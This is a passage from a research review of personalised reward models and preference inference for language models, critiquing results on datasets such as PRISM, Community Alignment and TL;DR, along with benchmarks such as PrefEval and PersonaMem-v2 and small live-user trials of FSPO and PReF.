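LoRe's released code stored each rejected reply as a list and each preferred reply as plain text, which added stray brackets and quotation marks to the rejected replies. The test data had the same fault, so the model could use these marks to predict about 98% of the held-out choices. When Eldagla and colleagues formatted both replies the same way and discarded 151 conversation turns that had no rejected reply, LoRe's accuracy fell to about 59%, the same as the pretrained reward model's.

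They also corrected a second fault in the code, which had taken the pretrained model's direction for scoring replies from the wrong layer of the network. LoRe can penalise components that stray from this direction.

The formatting fault doesn't fully explain the published results. Bose and colleagues reported an accuracy of 71%, not 98%, and their non-personalised model scored only 61%, although it could have detected the brackets just as easily. They may have run the methods on differently prepared data. Eldagla and colleagues say correspondence with Bose and colleagues indicates that a preprocessing fault affected the published accuracies, and Rezk and colleagues cite a public report of the problem.

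Two other studies of PRISM show no sign of this fault. If they had it, every trained method, including the non-personalised baseline, should score close to 98%. No method in Cai and colleagues' comparison exceeds 65.3% on PRISM, and none in Rezk and colleagues' exceeds 64.5% on the full test set.

### Gains on choices that people did not make

PReF and PAL report much larger gains on datasets with the same names. On PRISM, Shenfeld and colleagues found that PReF predicted preferences considerably better than a single reward model after fewer than ten answers, and that its replies had a win rate about ten points higher. But these results come from simulated judgments, which PReF needs for its decomposition.

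Rezk and colleagues examined the released code and found that each judgment came from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The program gave the model a participant's description, a prompt and two replies, and asked which reply that person would prefer. It also set the model's temperature to zero, so the model almost always gave its most probable answer. The judgments therefore contain little of the inconsistency found in human choices. The dataset has 90,450 of these judgments, on 1,809 pairs of replies.

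On the participants' actual choices, Rezk and colleagues' version of PReF scored 1.8 points below the non-personalised baseline.

PAL's largest gain also comes from simulated choices. Chen and colleagues report that PAL predicted 91.6% of new users' choices on TL;DR after ten examples, compared with 55.4% for a non-personalised model. They used a version of the dataset that replaces the workers' choices with a rule based on length. Most users always prefer the longer summary and the rest always prefer the shorter one, so a single comparison is enough to tell which group a user belongs to.

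PAL's results on the workers' own choices are mixed. Bose and colleagues found that it beat their baseline by 4.9 points for new workers when each training worker supplied 100 comparisons, but trailed it by 0.5 points when each supplied 150. In Cai and colleagues' tests, it was 1.9 points behind with 100 comparisons and 1.5 points behind with 150.

Rezk and colleagues' own TL;DR test probably uses length labels too. They describe its preferences as binary and stylistic, and report accuracies of 87% for PAL and 83% for LoRe, against 74% for the non-personalised baseline. No method in Cai and colleagues' comparison exceeded 70% on the workers' own choices. All these gains are better read as evidence about simulated users, even though the posts, summaries and conversations are real.

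### Separating shared from individual preferences

Comparing a personalised method with a separate baseline leaves some doubt about the source of any gain, because the two models may differ in other ways. Reward Basis Decomposition, the method in which Eldagla and colleagues add a personal deviation to a population term, avoids this problem by putting both parts in one model. The reward for user u is

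r(x, A) = e(x, A) · V(w̄ + δᵤ).

Here e(x, A) is an embedding of 4,096 numbers from a pretrained reward model, V contains K shared components, w̄ is the population term and δᵤ is the individual term. Training minimises

−(average log-probability of the recorded choices) + λ₁|Vw̄|² + λ₂ × (average of |Vδᵤ|² over users).

The penalty λ₁ limits the size of the shared reward function, and λ₂ limits the size of the individual differences δᵤ. Setting every δᵤ to zero after training leaves a non-personalised model, and the resulting change in held-out accuracy shows how much the individual differences contribute.

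On Community Alignment, they contributed almost nothing. Removing them changed accuracy by an average of 0.07 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.19, across five settings for the number of components and five runs of each. The model improved on the pretrained reward model by about three points, and almost all of that improvement came from the population term.

The penalty on individual differences could have hidden a real effect, so Eldagla and colleagues tested a wide range of penalties, including none. The individual terms still made no reliable difference. They also did not help when the analysis covered only the 141 users with at least 200 comparisons, or the 37 with at least 250.

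Eldagla and colleagues next tested the model on new users. They trained it on 140 people, froze V and w̄, and fitted only δᵤ for each of the other 60. The ± figures in the table are standard deviations over three runs.

| Comparisons from the new user | Population term alone | With an individual term | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
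| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

The loss of 1.2 points after five examples is about the size of the variation between runs, so the true loss could be zero. But no number of examples produced a gain. A strong enough prior would keep δᵤ close to zero and avoid most of the loss, which suggests that the penalty was too weak for so few answers.

On PRISM, Eldagla and colleagues found that a reward function fitted to one person predicted that person's choices about as well as a function fitted to a randomly chosen other person did. This is weaker evidence than the result on Community Alignment, because PRISM has fewer comparisons per person and the reported tests of different penalties used Community Alignment.

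The population term improves accuracy on both datasets, but it is partly specific to the dataset it was fitted to. A term fitted to PRISM predicted 59.8% of choices in Community Alignment, compared with 63.6% for the pretrained model and 70.5% for a term fitted to Community Alignment. A personalised method could therefore seem successful if its developer trained it on a dataset and compared it with a reward model not trained on that dataset.

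### Planted preferences

An individual contribution of zero could mean that the method cannot find individual preferences. Eldagla and colleagues therefore tested it on synthetic users with known preferences. A user's own reward function was 40 points more accurate than another user's. The test was favourable to the method because the users never made mistakes, each provided about 240 comparisons, and the dataset excluded pairs they were nearly indifferent between.

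Eldagla and colleagues' second control is closer to the real problem because it uses the embeddings of actual PRISM replies and only 15 comparisons per user. They chose a direction in the embedding space, removed the existing differences between preferred and rejected replies along it, and added an artificial difference so that half the users preferred replies further along the direction and the other half preferred replies less far along it. The model correctly predicted 83% of held-out choices, compared with 54% without the artificial difference. PRISM-sized samples are therefore large enough to reveal some individual preferences.

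However, the planted preference was extremely strong. The smallest difference Eldagla and colleagues added was half the typical length of the vector that separates two replies. With 4,096 dimensions, the ordinary difference along a randomly chosen direction is about 1/64 of that length, so the smallest planted difference was about 32 times as large. All users also belonged to one of two opposite groups, so the model had to learn only one bit about each person. The control rules out a basic failure of the method, but it doesn't show whether the method could detect a preference of realistic strength. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that real users may have weaker or differently encoded preferences that the method missed.

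### Why personalisation adds so little

A shortage of examples alone could explain the small gains on PRISM. Suppose people disagree on 20% of comparisons, 30% of people hold the minority view on each of those, and everyone picks the reply they favour 80% of the time. By the formula for the largest possible gain, perfect knowledge of every user would improve accuracy by 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.6, or 3.6 percentage points. A method that achieved a fifth of this gain from ten or so noisy answers would improve accuracy by about 0.7 points, the same as Meta Reward Modeling.

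A shortage of data is a less convincing explanation for the Community Alignment result, where even people with more than 250 comparisons showed no gain. The number of comparisons somewhat overstates the evidence, since choosing one reply out of four produces three comparisons. A person with 225 comparisons may have made only 75 decisions, though that is still far more than most assistants could ask of a new user.

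Inconsistent choices also reduce the possible gain. They could remove nearly all of it if people chose reliably when one reply was clearly better but almost at random when the choice was a matter of taste. In the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated their strong preferences more often than their slight ones, which gives this some support. None of the accuracy tests on these three datasets included repeated judgments, so they can't show how much inconsistency reduces the gain.

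Another explanation, from Zhang and colleagues, is that the replies people compare are often too similar to reveal differences in values. This probably affects PRISM. It should affect Community Alignment less, because Zhang and colleagues designed that dataset to offer more varied replies. Community Alignment still shows no individual contribution, which suggests that similar replies are not the whole explanation, although its replies may differ in ways that matter to few of the people who judged them.

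Instructions to annotators can have the same effect as similar replies. Chen and colleagues argue that strict guidelines make annotators apply the guidelines' criteria instead of their own. They cite TL;DR and datasets of preferences between generated images as examples. On one of the image datasets, PAL did better than earlier models even with a single prototype, which makes it non-personalised. When Chen and colleagues planted a preference for red or blue tones in the image data, PAL reached 95% accuracy and the non-personalised model reached 75%.

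The models may also represent replies with the wrong features. Eldagla and colleagues use embeddings from a reward model trained to give every reply one general score, as do most of the methods that Cai and colleagues compare. That training may have discarded features that people disagree about, such as whether a reply mentions religion, or kept them in a form that a weighted sum can't use. For instance, a person might want brief answers about cooking and long ones about politics, and a single weight on brevity can't represent both preferences.

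Two results count against this explanation. Rezk and colleagues fine-tuned the language model itself, so it could learn new features, and the non-personalised baseline still did better. SynthesizeMe works from text instead of embeddings, but its fine-tuned version beat the baseline by only 0.3 points on PRISM. Both tests used small models, of half a billion and eight billion parameters. A much stronger model might infer more from the same choices.

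Finally, people may not differ much on these tasks. This is most plausible for TL;DR, where the annotators that Dong and colleagues studied usually agreed with the majority. In Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues split 941 frequent contributors into halves and fitted a population term to each. The term from one half predicted 67.0% of the other half's choices, and that half's own term predicted 67.2%. The two groups therefore have similar average preferences, but individuals within each could still differ widely. PRISM can't settle the question either, because its participants seldom, if ever, judged the same pair.

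A better dataset could distinguish between several of these explanations before anyone trained a personalised model. Researchers would choose pairs of replies that clearly differ in values or style, show the same pairs to many people, and repeat some of them a few days later. They could then compare how often people disagree with each other with how often they disagree with their own earlier choices, as Saravanan and colleagues propose. This would show whether there was anything to personalise. If there was, and personalised models still failed to beat the baseline, the problem would be the features, the method or the number of examples.

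## Inferring preferences from conversations and past writing

Most people who use an assistant never compare two responses to the same prompt, so methods that learn from comparisons have no data from them. But their conversations contain remarks about what they like, complaints, and documents they want help with. A single remark, such as "I don't like jazz", can reveal a preference that dozens of comparisons might miss. Most messages are irrelevant to the next request, though, so the system has to find the few that are relevant and work out what they imply.

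### Preferences planted in long conversations

Researchers test this by planting a preference in a conversation, adding unrelated messages, and then making a request for which the preference matters. Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, built a benchmark called PrefEval from 1,000 pairs of a preference and a request. They wrote the requests so that an ordinary answer would probably go against the preference. For example, someone who dislikes jazz might ask for travel tips for New Orleans. Each preference comes in three forms:

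- The user states it in one sentence.
- The assistant offers several options, and the user accepts or rejects some of them.
- The user mentions it once during four to eight turns about something else.

The unrelated messages come from real conversations with chatbots and run to as many as 100,000 tokens. A language model, Claude 3 Sonnet, judges whether the final response is helpful and respects the preference. When the researchers checked 200 of its judgments by hand, 5% were wrong.

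Even with stated preferences, accuracy fell from about 80% to below 30% once five turns separated the preference from the request, and to near zero after 30 or more. The table shows results for the strongest models tested, on requests for restaurants while travelling. The reminder is one added sentence that tells the model to consider the user's earlier preferences.

| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, reminder |
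|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

The reminder helps distinguish failing to retrieve a preference from failing to use it. After 10 turns, Gemini could follow the preference but usually didn't unless reminded. After 300 turns, the reminder no longer helped, so the model probably could no longer retrieve the preference. OpenAI's o1-preview could still retrieve it after 300 turns but failed to use it. For most models, searching the conversation for messages similar to the request and adding them to the prompt worked better than a reminder.

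These results don't show whether developers should add the reminder to every prompt. In PrefEval, the planted preference always matters to the final request, so applying it every time can't hurt a model's score. In real use, the same reminder might lead an assistant to apply a preference where it is irrelevant, such as by mentioning jazz to someone asking about a tax form.

All these models date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable, but the pattern has not disappeared. In March 2026, *Towards Natural Personalization* reported that even capable models did markedly worse as the history grew longer and as users expressed their preferences less directly.

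Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *PersonaMem-v2*, study preferences that users never state. Their 1,000 simulated users use the assistant as a tool. For example, one asks for help polishing an email that happens to reveal what they like to eat. Each preference appears in a conversation of two to six turns, and the researchers join these conversations into histories of up to 32,000 tokens. A longer version reaches 128,000 tokens by adding debugging and mathematics sessions that reveal nothing about the user. The final question has four reasonable answers, but only one suits the user, so random guessing is right 25% of the time.

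The paper gives two accuracy ranges for leading OpenAI models, 37% to 48% in its abstract and 40% to 55% for versions of GPT-5 in its main text. If a model can answer a share k of the questions and picks at random from four options on the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. By this formula, k is 16% at an accuracy of 37% and 40% at an accuracy of 55%. GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, which reason at length before answering, were among the most accurate, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that weak reasoning limits performance more than the length of the history does. These models are now more than a year old.

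Jiang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 18,000 similar questions. It reached 53% when it read the whole history. A second version reads the history in chunks. After each chunk, it rewrites a note of at most 2,000 tokens about the user, without knowing what the user will ask later. It then answers from the note alone. This version reached 55%, even though the note was a sixteenth as long as the history. A user could also read and correct the note, as with POPI's summaries.

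The claim that the small model outperforms GPT-5 is less certain. In the second range the paper reports, the best version of GPT-5 does equally well. GPT-5 also generated all the conversations and questions, so the small model had been trained on questions from the same source as the test. Some of its gain may come from learning how GPT-5 tends to hide a preference, which would help little with real people.

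### Given and inferred personas

*PersonaFeedback* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives a model a written persona, so it tests only whether the model can act on preferences, not whether it can infer them. The model chooses which of two responses suits the persona better, and its answer is correct if it matches the majority choice of nine human evaluators.

GPT-4.1 had the highest overall accuracy, at 80.0%. On questions written for a particular persona, it scored 90.6% on the easy pairs, 76.5% on the medium ones and 69.1% on the hard ones. The easy pairs contain a personalised response and a general or unsuitable one, and in many of them the correct response can be identified by its length. A reward model's verbosity score was higher for the correct response in 84% of these pairs.

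Tao and colleagues' sorting rule suggests that people don't find the hard pairs challenging, although the paper says they may. The rule kept pairs on which the evaluators' agreement, corrected for chance, was above 0.4, where 1 is perfect, and classed those up to 0.6 as hard. If chance agreement is 50%, a vote of 7 to 2 gives 0.22, 8 to 1 gives 0.56 and a unanimous vote gives 1. The hard pairs would then be those with a single dissenter, so an evaluator would match the majority on them 89% of the time, well above any model's score.

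Models that reason at length did no better here than ordinary chat models, although they led on PersonaMem-v2. Reasoning may help a model infer a preference from scattered hints but add little once the model has been given the persona. The two benchmarks differ in too many ways to establish this.

Tao and colleagues also replaced the persona with retrieved "memories" of the user, and accuracy dropped to about the level of models with no information about the user. The memories were posts and reviews from public datasets that a language model predicted the persona would find interesting, not things the user had said or written. They were weak evidence about the person, so the drop in accuracy is not strong evidence against retrieval.

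*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao et al., 2026) uses the histories of real people who asked questions online. Each of the 2,830 test questions comes with about five points that the asker wanted an answer to cover. For a question about a problem at work, one point was communication with the supervisor. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covers the points and another that avoids them, and the model being tested has to pick the one that covers them.

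The best model, again Gemini 3 Flash, scored between 72% and 76% in the three subject areas. These scores don't measure how well it infers preferences, because it received only the question and the two answers. It could do better than guessing because many of the points are ones most people would want covered. Human raters also found the rejected answers somewhat less helpful in general, rating them 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the preferred answers.

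The informative comparison is between different descriptions of the same user:

| What the model receives about the user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 72% to 76% for the best model |
| Ten relevant past questions | Generally lower than with nothing |
| Points that a trained model inferred from those questions | About the same as with nothing, and often higher |
| The points the user actually wanted | 98% to 99% |

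The model could therefore follow the user's preferences easily once it was given them, and nearly all the difficulty was in inferring them. The last row slightly overstates the model's ability, because Gemini had written the correct answer from the same list of points. The second row covers ordinary reward models, which had not been trained to use a user's history.

Methods designed for personalisation did not close the gap. A Bradley–Terry model built on a three-billion-parameter language model scored 69% to 71% without the persona text, while PAL and VPL scored 51% to 57% with it. However, the researchers had to alter PAL and VPL because each person in the data has only one question and no recorded comparisons.

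### Good ranking and good writing

Picking the better of two responses is different from writing a good one. On PRISM, Rezk and colleagues found that accurate reward models lost much of their advantage when combined with a language model. They then built a writing test, Pref-LaMP, in which a system writes a title for a research paper from its abstract, and the researchers compare it with the title the author wrote. The 126 test authors each have about 49 examples.

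The main measure is ROUGE-1, which counts the words two texts share. Suppose the author wrote "Learning user preferences from few examples" and the system wrote "Few-shot preference learning from user choices". If "few-shot" counts as two words, the titles have six and seven words and share four: "learning", "user", "from" and "few". ROUGE-1 is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both titles, or 8/13, usually written as 61.5. "Preference" and "preferences" count as different words unless the program reduces words to their stems.

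Rezk and colleagues compared two ways of personalising the title. In reward-guided decoding, a reward model scores possible next words as the language model writes, and the system picks the one with the best combination of reward and probability. The simpler method puts eight of the author's earlier examples in the prompt, chosen at random or by similarity to the new abstract.

| Size of language model | No personalisation | Best reward-guided method | Random examples | Retrieved examples |
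|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 40.3 | 41.4 | 38.2 | 40.0 |
| 1.5 billion | 43.8 | 45.5 | 43.1 | 44.0 |
| 3 billion | 44.9 | 45.2 | 45.6 | 46.8 |
| 7 billion | 45.5 | 46.0 | 47.4 | 48.9 |

Retrieved examples beat the best reward-guided method by 2.9 points at seven billion parameters. The smallest model did worse with examples than without, presumably because it was too small to use them well. Current assistants are much larger than any of these models, which is a reason to prefer examples for them.

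LoRe was the best reward-guided method at seven billion parameters, scoring 45.97, but the non-personalised reward model scored 45.96. The non-personalised model was also much better at ranking, picking the author's title 85% of the time compared with 66% for LoRe. Across all the methods, the correlation between ranking accuracy and ROUGE-1 was between −0.11 and −0.15, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. With only about ten methods, these correlations are too weak to suggest a relationship.

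This may be partly because the ranking task isn't very personal. The rejected title belongs to another paper with a similar abstract, so a reader who knows nothing about the author can often pick the right title from the abstract alone. The rewards may also have had almost no effect on the writing. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, three reward models with accuracies of 85%, 67% and 66% all gave a ROUGE-1 of 45.47, which is unlikely unless the generated titles were nearly identical. The result is therefore a reason for caution about one way of using reward models, but it doesn't prove that accurate ones are useless.

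The results also show that a reward model's scores can be misleading when they are used to evaluate text that the same model guided. The non-personalised reward model scored its guided titles above the unguided ones 99.9% of the time, but ROUGE-1 improved by about half a point.

ROUGE-1 gives a low score to a good title that uses different words from the original, even if the author might have been equally happy with it. Retrieved examples can also raise the score without conveying any style, since researchers reuse the vocabulary of their field. A second measure, which compares meanings instead of exact words, also favoured retrieved examples at seven billion parameters, but it too rewards getting the topic right. The experiment lacks a control in which the prompt contains another author's titles. If those helped just as much, the improvement would come from showing the model what academic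 titles look like in general rather than how this author writes them.

Ma, Gao and colleagues argue that a better ranking benchmark can predict the quality of generated text. They ranked six reward models by accuracy on Personalized RewardBench and then by the quality of the answers each one helped to produce. The rank correlation was 0.26 when the reward model chose the best of 16 drafts and 0.37 when it was used to train the language model. Both correlations are higher than those for two older benchmarks. But correlations of this size easily arise by chance with only six models, so they don't support the paper's claim that the benchmark is a faithful predictor.

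### Choosing among drafts without preference labels

In *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026), a language model with seven billion parameters reads some of the user's earlier texts and writes 64 drafts, and a much smaller network scores the drafts to pick one. The small network's input is the language model's internal values for the request, the user's history and the draft, not the text itself.

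To train the network, the researchers compare each draft with the text the user actually wrote, using ROUGE-L, which counts the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts. In the example above, this sequence has only two words, such as "learning from", so the score falls to 30.8. The network learns to predict these scores across many users. It needs no preference labels and has no user-specific parameters, but the training users must have written reference texts.

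With a perfect selector, results would have improved steadily as the number of drafts rose to 64. The best of four general reward models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, achieved less than 12% of that gain on eight of nine datasets. The small network outperformed all four models on all nine datasets.

The researchers also tested it against methods that learn from each user's own comparisons. They created the comparisons from up to eight of the user's past texts, treating the draft with the higher ROUGE-L score as the preferred one. The task was to explain why a product or place would suit the user.

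| Method | Comparisons from the user | Amazon | Yelp | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPO | Yes | 26.9 | 19.6 | 17.4 |
| New ranking network | No | 26.4 | 19.1 | 16.9 |
| VPL | Yes | 26.3 | 19.2 | 17.0 |
| PAL | Yes | 26.0 | 19.0 | 16.1 |
| PReF | Yes | 26.0 | 17.9 | 15.3 |
| LoRe | Yes | 25.0 | 18.0 | 15.4 |
| SynthesizeMe | Yes | 19.6 | 16.9 | 13.8 |

Ma, Zhang and Zhao then ran the kind of control that Pref-LaMP lacks, giving each selector another user's data. This changed the score of every trained method, including their own, by at most 0.08 points. The selectors had therefore learned what these texts are generally like and almost nothing about the individual user. They argue that the drafts are already personal because the language model had the user's history in its prompt when it wrote them. That may be true, but the swap doesn't test it. A test would need drafts written from another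 user's history, or from none.

Scores were generally higher for people with more past writing. For tweets, they rose from 41.0 for users with fewer than 10 past tweets to 44.6 for those with 50 to 99. But the prompt always contained only three past tweets, and the groups consisted of different people, so the longer history may not be the cause.

In three of the nine datasets, the reference texts are the preferred answers from Personalized RewardBench. Gemini 3 Flash wrote those answers, although the paper states that the target users wrote all the reference texts.

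### Learning from follow-up messages

Users often react to a response by asking for a shorter version or pointing out a mistake. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use these reactions to change the model itself. Their method relies on the fact that a model can usually see what was wrong with its response once it has read the complaint:

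1. The model writes a response y to the conversation x, and the user replies with a message o.
2. The same model reads x and o together, and recomputes the probability of each word in its original response.
3. For each word, the system calculates

A = log P(word | x, o, earlier words) − log P(word | x, earlier words).

4. Training makes words with a positive A more likely in future and words with a negative A less likely.

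Suppose the model begins an email with "Hey" and the user asks for a more formal tone. If "Hey" had a probability of 20% before the request and 2% after it, A is log(0.02/0.20), or −2.3, and the model becomes less likely to open emails that way. If the user instead changes the subject, the probabilities barely change and the model learns almost nothing. The method doesn't require a rating or a second response.

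In the main personalisation test, Qwen3-4B wrote summaries for a user who likes concise, casual and beginner-friendly text. Its responses beat the original model's in more than 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions, and in more than 95% after 200. When the researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 interactions, the model soon reversed its style.

Another language model, Qwen3-8B, simulated the users in these tests. It read the profile and wrote the follow-up messages, then used the same profile to judge the contests. It was told to comment only on how well the response fitted the profile, so every message was about the three traits being tested. Real users often say nothing about style, so 50 of their messages would contain much less information about their preferences. The judge also ignored whether the summaries were accurate. For more complex preferences, the researchers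 had to use a stronger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, because the smaller ones became unreliable as simulated users and judges.

Putting the profile in the original model's prompt worked about as well as the training, and it works from the first message. Training is more attractive when nobody has written a profile, but it requires a separately modified model for each user.

The same study used real conversations only to improve a model for users in general. Training Qwen3-8B on 14,000 conversations selected for signs of feedback raised its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a general benchmark, from 49.3% to 51.9%, compared with 50.7% for a random sample of the same size. The selected conversations came from a collection that keeps only about 3% of the original conversations, which suggests that users rarely give clear feedback.

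Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models*, also learn from simulated conversations, but they leave the assistant unchanged. They train a second model to infer a profile from the user's history and rewrite each request to include what the user probably wants. This works with commercial models whose parameters are secret. In the training data, any follow-up request counts as a sign of dissatisfaction, and the end of a conversation counts as success. With real people, that rule would penalise a response that interested the user enough to ask another question, and reward one that made the user give up.

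### What models assume when evidence is thin

When a user's history contains only one or two hints of a preference, a model has to rely on assumptions about similar people. To expose this, Jiang and colleagues gave their simulated users some preferences that fit a stereotype of the persona and others that contradict one. GPT-5 proposed each preference, then read it without the persona and guessed what sort of person would hold it. If the guess was far from the actual persona, the preference counted as anti-stereotypical.

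Averaged over all the models tested, accuracy was lower for anti-stereotypical preferences, even though the conversations contained evidence for them. It was also lower when a preference had changed over time, and when the model had to distinguish the user's preferences from somebody else's. For example, a person who asks for a translation of a friend's message about astrology may not believe in astrology. The results are broken down by type of preference, so they don't show which cue, such as a name, a dialect or a stated age, led to a wrong guess. The stereotype labels came from GPT-5, so they reflect its associations rather than how common each preference is.

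Some reliance on group averages is reasonable. Suppose 80% of engineers like technical explanations, and one engineer asks the assistant to replace an equation with words. If people who dislike technical explanations are three times as likely to ask for this, the odds that the engineer likes them fall from 4:1 to 4:3. That is a probability of 57%, so the best guess is still that the engineer likes them. A second, independent hint of the same strength lowers the probability to 31%. But if the model starts from an incorrect estimate of 95%, it needs three hints to change its guess. An exaggerated stereotype therefore makes even a model that weighs evidence perfectly slower to adapt to people who differ from their group.

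A benchmark can also reward such assumptions. Tao and colleagues describe a user from Northeast China who asks what to eat after skiing. The retrieved memories were about a fat-loss diet, and the researchers fault the model because it couldn't tailor its advice to the region's cold climate and eating habits. But the diet may be a better guide to what this person wants to eat than their birthplace is.

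## Trials with live participants and evidence from deployed assistants

Researchers have tested two of the methods described earlier, FSPO and PReF, with live participants, who are the best judges of responses personalised for them. In both trials, participants usually preferred the personalised response, but neither trial shows how much of that preference came from tailoring the response to the individual.

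### FSPO and PReF with real users

Singh and colleagues recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website that finds paid participants for studies. Each person first chose between two responses to each of nine questions. FSPO, trained only on data from simulated users, then answered 11 new questions with that person's choices in its prompt. Participants preferred FSPO's responses to the original Llama model's in 68.2% of comparisons, and to those of a version fine-tuned to imitate varied responses from the simulated data in 72.3%.

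Singh and colleagues removed some obvious differences between the responses. They told the original model to write about 250 words in plain paragraphs, as FSPO does. They also made sure both responses had the same number of suggestions, since a longer list is more likely to contain something the reader likes.

The trial used everyday questions that invite recommendations, such as what to do at the weekend. Singh and colleagues left out contested values so that any bias the model amplified would do little harm. The trial therefore did not test whether FSPO could tell whether a bereaved user was devout or secular.

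The paper's significance test gives a p-value of about 0.000000006. At a win rate of 68%, a p-value that small requires roughly 250 independent answers, so the test apparently counted answers and not people. But one person's answers are related, because someone who likes FSPO's general style will keep choosing it. The basic finding still holds, because even if each of the 50 people had given the same verdict every time, with 34 choosing FSPO, the p-value would be about 0.008. However, the reported margin of 1.9 points understates the uncertainty about the size of the advantage.

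Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on 28 volunteers, although their breakdown of the results covers 25. The volunteers were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in science and engineering. For each of 30 prompts, they chose between two responses or picked neither. PReF selected the first 15 pairs to learn the person's weights. The other 15 prompts were random, and for these the volunteers compared a GPT-4o response with a personalised version of it. They didn't know that the two halves had different purposes. The personalised version won 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%).

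That interval is about twice as wide as 420 independent answers would give, so it probably allows for differences between people. Some volunteers chose the personalised response almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. If FSPO's participants varied as much and each gave five answers per rival, the interval around its 68% would be roughly 60% to 76%.

PReF could not adjust GPT-4o's parameters, so GPT-4o instead revised its own response many times, each time in a style defined by two random attributes, such as humorous and concise. PReF then picked the revision with the highest predicted reward. Its reward components came from the simulated users of the Attributes dataset, so the trial shows that components learned from simulation can be of some use with real people. But only the personalised responses had been revised. The volunteers may also have had similar tastes. If most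 young scientists like short, confident answers, a single fixed style could have won just as often.

Both trials also needed a control in which people compare responses personalised to them with responses personalised to somebody else. When Ma, Zhang and Zhao swapped one user's data for another's, the scores of their draft selectors hardly changed. Another good control would be a non-personalised model with the same amount of preference training. Kirk and colleagues designed their experiment with returning PRISM participants around this second control. Each person judged the original model, a model fine-tuned on everyone's preferences, a model with weights fitted to that person, and a model personalised through its prompt. Participants also rated how likely it was that each model knew their preferences.

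### Why people's verdicts look better than recorded choices

On the recorded choices of real people, personalised methods gained at most a point over a good baseline, and sometimes nothing. One reason the live trials look so much better is that a system writing new responses can make them differ by any amount. Suppose a user has a weight of 0.5 on brevity. If two recorded responses differ in brevity by only 0.2, the user picks the shorter one with probability σ(0.1), or 52.5%, so even perfect knowledge of the weight barely improves held-out accuracy. A system that knows the weight can instead write a response that is briefer by 2, which the user prefers with probability σ(1), giving a win rate of 73%.

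The choice of questions matters too, because people can reasonably want different weekends, while most readers of a Reddit post want roughly the same summary. A trial held in one sitting also avoids the changes of mind seen in the three-day retest.

The third reason is that FSPO's human trial didn't include a baseline fitted to everyone's data, whereas tests on recorded choices compare personalised reward models with one. In Singh and colleagues' simulation, such a baseline beat the original model in 72.4% of comparisons, more than the 68.2% FSPO achieved with people. The judges differ, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, but general improvement, rather than personalisation, could account for the entire human result. The trial's comparison with a fine-tuned model doesn't rule this out, because that model seems to have been weaker than the original, since FSPO beat it more often.

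Singh and colleagues report one large gain on recorded choices: on PRISM, FSPO predicted 82.8% of held-out choices, compared with 61.7% for a model trained on everyone's preferences. That is far above every result in Cai and colleagues' comparison, and above even the higher estimate of the limit set by people's inconsistency. The short appendix reporting this figure gives few details of how the comparisons were split. PRISM participants often chose one reply out of several, which produces several comparisons with the same winner. If some of those were in the prompt and another was in the test, the model could have identified the winning reply from the prompt. That is only a guess, but the result needs replication before it can outweigh the others.

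### Asking the user

A system can also simply ask. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, call their version generative active task elicitation, or GATE. A language model reads the conversation so far, asks whatever question it expects to be most informative, and repeats this until time runs out. They tried three kinds of question:

- Concrete cases, such as whether the user would read a particular invented article.
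- Yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user enjoys reading about health.
- Open-ended questions, such as which hobbies the user has and why.

The study used GPT-4 and had 388 participants across three tasks: recommending articles, judging when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and deciding which strings look like valid email addresses. Each participant had up to five minutes, with no fixed number of questions, and then judged a set of test cases. GPT-4 predicted these judgments from the transcript. Its score on each case was the probability it assigned to the participant's actual answer.

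Questions did better than a paragraph written by the user in six of ten settings, and in seven of ten when the score also rewarded learning quickly. Yes-or-no questions did better in every setting. But each combination of task and method had only about 20 to 30 participants, and the moral task was too small to establish a difference.

GATE predicted article preferences significantly better than a method based on people's labels for randomly chosen articles, particularly with open-ended questions. Labelling random articles was the study's closest condition to passive inference. The study did not compare GATE with inference from a user's past conversations, which requires no extra time from the user.

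Participants generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing a description, and often less so. They also overestimated how complete their descriptions were. People who had described their taste in articles rated their coverage of it 5.3 out of 7 at first, and 3.9 after seeing the test cases. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". In the email task, GPT-4 predicted slightly worse with the written descriptions than with no information, though this may be noise.

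Questioning people might also change what they want, for instance by making them think about an issue for the first time. To check for this, Li and colleagues compared the test answers of people who had been questioned with those of people who had only written a description, and found no systematic shift.

*Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) reports that prompted language models ask relevant questions but not the most informative ones. Like a comparison, a question reveals little about a person if almost everyone answers it the same way.

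The baseline in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) is a language model that asks one question per turn about how the user wants information presented, often on a scale from 1 to 5. An answer on this scale can reveal more than twice as much as a choice between two responses. The model then writes a profile that lists each preference with the remark that supports it, and leaves out anything the user had no strong view on.

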